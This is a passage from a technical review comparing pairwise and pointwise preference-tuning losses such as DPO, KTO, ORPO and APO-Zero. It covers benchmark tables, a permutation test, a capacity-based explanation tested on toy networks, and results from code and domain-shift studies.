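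$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta o_w-\beta o_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma(\beta o_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta o_l).$$

The original versions of ORPO and ASFT combined this loss with an SFT term in a single stage and had no $\beta$. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved SFT into its own stage and added $\beta$. In a preliminary test, the separate stage raised ORPO's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 14.8 to 24.1 and ASFT's from 14.5 to 16.4. In the main experiment, tuning $\beta$ instead of leaving it at 1 added another 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

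Cal-DPO combines a pairwise term similar to DPO's with pointwise squared penalties, which pull the chosen response's log-ratio towards $1/(2\beta)$ and the rejected one's towards $-1/(2\beta)$. At the $\beta$ chosen for Llama 3.1 8B, those targets are about 1,700 and −1,700. The penalties then far outweigh the pairwise term, so calling the loss pointwise is reasonable.

### Results by model and task

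The groups separated completely on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.27 | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO | 26.82 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
| IPO | 28.18 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO | 27.65 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO | 28.25 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-Zero | 23.15 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA | 23.21 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO | 23.19 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT | 20.82 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

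On Arena-Hard, the pairwise losses scored between 19.0 and 21.5 and the pointwise ones between 13.5 and 17.3. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so the gap between DPO and APO-Zero is not conclusive by itself. Whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than whether it used log-ratios or log-odds. ORPO, which uses log-odds, did about as well as the pairwise losses that use log-ratios, while ASFT, which also uses log-odds, scored 7.4 points lower than ORPO on both chat benchmarks. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss also scored higher than every pointwise one on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

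The gap mostly disappeared on an easier task and on a smaller model. When Llama 3.2 3B summarized Reddit posts, its summaries beat the reference summaries in 90.2% to 92.6% of comparisons with seven of the eight losses, and in 87.2% with ASFT. APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, had the highest win rate. On UltraFeedback, the same model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores ranged from 10.56 to 11.43 with pairwise losses and from 10.33 to 10.63 with pointwise ones.

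To test the losses without an AI judge, the team trained Qwen2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions to mathematics problems. Averaged over six benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.9 to 30.2 with pairwise losses and 28.4 to 29.4 with pointwise ones. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 31.5 to 32.8 with pairwise losses and 30.8 to 31.0 with pointwise ones. These ranges no longer overlapped, but the lowest pairwise score was only half a point above the highest pointwise score.

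The team also tried two other scores from recent work in both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, so that only the form of the loss differed. With the AlphaPO score, the pairwise version led by 0.2 points on the smaller Qwen model and 2.4 on the larger. With the other score, it led by 0.3 and 0.9 points, respectively.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses on Llama 3.1 8B is unlikely to come from one lucky hyperparameter setting. Averaged over each loss's three best AlpacaEval results, the lowest pairwise score was 25.67 and the highest pointwise score was 22.75. But the range of learning rates may have been too narrow. DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tried, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO at the lowest, so a wider range might have improved either group.

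The amount of SFT data also mattered. With 5–10% of the UltraChat conversations, every loss reached at least 95% of its full-data score. Pairwise losses consistently beat pointwise ones only when SFT used more than about 5% of the conversations. At 3%, ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO, although it was the weakest loss in the main experiment.

### How the permutation test works

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the grouping with a permutation test. For each of the 70 ways to divide the eight losses into two groups of four, the test computes the difference between the groups' average scores. The p-value is the share of divisions with a difference at least as large as the actual one. Its minimum is 1/70, or about 0.014, which it reaches only when the pairwise losses have the four highest scores.

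| Measure | Llama 3.2 3B: difference (p) | Llama 3.1 8B: difference (p) |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 0.49 (0.057) | 5.13 (0.014) |
| AlpacaEval, unadjusted | 1.51 (0.014) | 7.36 (0.014) |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 (0.014) | 4.85 (0.014) |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 (0.443) | 0.25 (0.014) |

The results for the smaller model are therefore mixed. Pairwise losses took the top four places on two measures, but their lead was small, and practically zero on MT-Bench. The p-value depends more on the order of the losses than on the size of the gap, so leads of 1.40 and 4.85 points get the same value.

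The test also treats the eight losses as interchangeable examples, although several are closely related. All four measures for each model come from the same eight policies, so the four low p-values for Llama 3.1 8B aren't independent confirmations.

### The capacity explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's limited capacity on moving all the scores for a prompt up or down together, which doesn't change the order of the responses.

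The comparison B ≻ C from the running example shows where the push comes from. Suppose again that the model already gives both responses their true rewards, 1.0 and 0.5 on the first prompt and −2.0 and −2.5 on the harder one. The pointwise loss is $-\log\sigma(r_B)-\log\sigma(-r_C)$. A positive number means that training raises the score:

| Prompt and loss | Push on B | Push on C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
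| First prompt, pairwise | +0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| First prompt, pointwise | +0.27 | −0.62 | −0.35 |
| Harder prompt, pairwise | +0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Harder prompt, pointwise | +0.88 | −0.08 | +0.80 |

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so its gradients on those scores always cancel. The pointwise gradients usually leave a net change, which here lowers the scores on the first prompt and raises them on the harder one. This brings the two prompts' average scores closer together, so the model learns to remove the prompt offset even though it already ranks B and C correctly.

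According to the paper, a model with plenty of capacity for its task can remove the offsets and still learn the rankings, so both losses do well. A model with very little capacity can't do much to remove the offsets, so both losses do about equally badly. Between these extremes, a model trained with a pointwise loss uses some of its capacity to remove the offsets, leaving less for difficult comparisons.

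The researchers tested this idea with very small neural networks. Each of the 2,000 artificial prompts was a random number between 0 and 1. Each prompt had two responses, which were also numbers, and the higher response almost always won. In one version, the researchers created a prompt offset by adding 0.9 to both responses whenever the prompt was below 0.5. The network saw the prompt and scored one response at a time. It had between one and eight hidden units, and the researchers averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

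They measured the remaining offset with an intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC}=2\,\frac{\text{variance of the prompts' average scores}}{\text{variance of all scores}}-1.$$

For B and C on the two prompts above, it is 0.95, because most of the variation is between prompts. If a model removes the offset and scores B at 0.25 and C at −0.25 on both prompts, the value falls to −1.

Without an offset in the data, all the losses were equally accurate at every network size. With an offset, the pointwise losses reduced the correlation more than the pairwise losses did. As the explanation predicts, the two kinds were then similarly accurate with one hidden unit, the pairwise losses were clearly more accurate with three, and the two were about equal again with more than four.

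The toy task fits the explanation well. A network can rank every pair correctly by outputting the response's number and ignoring the prompt, so it can do so without removing the offset. The evidence from language models is less direct. The correlation was higher with pairwise losses on Llama 3.1 8B, as expected, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

The values of $\beta$ raise another doubt, because the toy experiments fixed $\beta$ at 1 but NCA did best on Llama 3.1 8B at 0.0003. At that value, if the chosen response has a log-ratio of −50 and the rejected one −100, NCA pushes the first up with a force of 0.256 and the second down with 0.246 (leaving out the common factor $\beta$). These nearly cancel, so the loss puts little net pressure on the prompt's average. The theory shows that pointwise losses generally push on this average, but not that the push is large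 enough to explain a gap of 5 points.

It is also hard to tell in advance which tasks count as intermediate. Pairwise losses did clearly better than pointwise losses on Mistral 7B in chat but not on Qwen 7B in mathematics. The explanation fits both results only if the mathematics was too hard for Qwen or easy enough that Qwen had spare capacity. Limited training time could have the same effect as limited capacity, since each chat policy was trained for only one pass through the pairs.

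### Why this isn't a test of unpaired labels

All eight losses used comparison data, so the level towards which a pointwise loss pushed the scores came from its formula, and any effort spent reaching that level was probably wasted. With real binary labels, the level would partly reflect the annotators' judgement. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the offsets is useful.

KTO wasn't among the eight losses, but APO-Zero is very close to it. For a chosen response with log-ratio $\ell_w$ and a rejected one with $\ell_l$, APO-Zero's loss is

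$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}}=-\sigma(\beta\ell_w)+\sigma(\beta\ell_l).$$

With equal class weights and the reference point fixed at zero, KTO's loss on the same pair is APO-Zero's loss plus 1. The constant doesn't affect training, so the two losses are equivalent. Standard KTO moves the reference point, which helped in the 2024 tests, so it might have done better than APO-Zero here, but we can't tell from the study.

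The training data were also fixed. Pairwise and pointwise data could compare differently when a policy keeps generating new responses and receiving new labels, and the authors don't extend their conclusions to that case.

### DPO and KTO on code

In their 2026 work on code, Nechnech and colleagues also compared ordinary DPO and KTO, using pass or fail labels for whole programs. Averaging the pass rates on their seven programming benchmarks gives:

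| Model | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 40.8 | 41.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 51.1 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 49.6 | 50.1 | 50.1 |

KTO was ahead in seven of the 21 individual results, DPO was ahead in six, and they tied in eight. KTO's largest lead was 2.4 points on HumanEval, or about four of its 164 problems. KTO's learning rate was twice DPO's, which is at the low end of the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend.

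Neither method improved these models by more than 1.5 points on average, which left little room for a difference between them. The models had already been trained extensively on code. When Nechnech and colleagues added more detailed labels to KTO, covering individual functions, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on the hardest part of BigCodeBench rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. Switching between DPO and plain KTO had made no difference on that test.

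### DPO and KTO in a new domain

A policy may also have to answer prompts unlike those in its preference data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested this with summaries. People had compared summaries of informal Reddit posts, and the researchers wanted a model that could summarize news articles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on the pairs and with KTO on the same pairs split into binary labels, and varied the SFT data. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the model's news summary to the human-written reference:

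| SFT data | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 41.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 38.3 | 51.1 |
| Reddit and news summaries | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| News summaries | 56.8 | 56.4 |
| Synthetic news summaries, with synthetic preferences | 78.5 | 83.0 |

Changing the SFT data changed which loss did better on news. After SFT on Reddit summaries, DPO beat KTO by 85.2% to 81.1% on Reddit posts but did much worse on news. Adding news summaries to the SFT data put DPO 13 points ahead on news. Without SFT, DPO led by 17 points, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues had found the opposite with older Llama models.

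For the last row, the researchers had a larger model write new summaries of the articles, then labelled these as preferred and the original human summaries as rejected. This partly explains the high scores, because the test compared the policy's summaries with human summaries of the kind it had learned to avoid. SFT on the larger model's summaries reached 83.4% without preference training, and neither DPO nor KTO improved on it.

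Karouzos and colleagues also trained the model on answers to engineering questions and tested it on cooking questions. DPO led by 3.0 points after SFT on engineering and by 6.4 after SFT on cooking, while KTO led by 7.5 after SFT on both. Judging from these results, a developer moving to a new domain should try different SFT data before choosing between the two losses.

### Why the results disagree

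The most sharply conflicting results come from two experiments with nearly the same model and data. Both started from Mistral 7B, used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preferences, and compared DPO with APO-Zero or an equivalent loss. In the 2024 experiment, that loss was KTO with the reference point fixed at zero, and it beat DPO on AlpacaEval, 12.1 to 7.8. Gorbatovski and colleagues used APO-Zero itself and found that DPO did better.

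Tuning is the most likely reason for the change. Ethayarajh and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried that value but found 0.005 best for DPO on Mistral, so the policy in the earlier experiment may have stayed too close to the reference model. Tuning also raised the scores of the pointwise losses. On AlpacaEval without length adjustment, NCA and Cal-DPO reached 17.7 and 18.4 in the later study, above the 12.5 that standard KTO scored in 2024. The studies also used different batch sizes, optimizers and starting checkpoints, and details of the judging may have differed, so $\beta$ may not account for all of the change.

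Tuning can easily matter more than whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. Tuning $\beta$ raised ASFT's win rate on Reddit summaries by 43.4 points. A researcher who tuned DPO but left ASFT at its default would have reported a large advantage for pairwise training, most of it due to $\beta$.

Differences in the use of SFT explain another part of the disagreement. The significant Llama results in KTO's favour came from models without SFT, where DPO's answers became long and incoherent. The later study used SFT before every loss. The 2024 win rates for KTO and DPO were already close after SFT, so the two papers' results conflict less than their headline claims.

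The choice of benchmark also matters. KTO's largest published lead over DPO was on GSM8K after training on general chat data, where DPO scored only 1 point above SFT alone. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen 7B on mathematics solutions, DPO raised its GSM8K score from 66.8 to 83.0, while the four pointwise losses reached 79.1 to 82.7. KTO's 2024 result may therefore reflect how well each method preserved or brought out existing mathematical ability more than how well it learns mathematics from labels. In Guo and colleagues' experiment with Mistral, whether DPO or KTO did better also depended on the test.

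Noisy labels could also favour KTO in some datasets, as "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" argues. But noise alone can't explain why the winner changed between the two Mistral experiments, since both used UltraFeedback. To test whether noise favours KTO, researchers would need to add known shares of wrong labels and retune both losses at each noise level.

A developer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data needs a different experiment, because most of these studies trained pointwise losses on labels derived from comparisons. People who judge a response alone often disagree with people who compare it with another. The code experiment did start with a separate verdict on each program, but those verdicts were test results, which don't depend on how an annotator is asked. A fairer test would collect ratings and comparisons of the same responses, spend the same amount on each,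 and tune a suitable loss for each set of labels.
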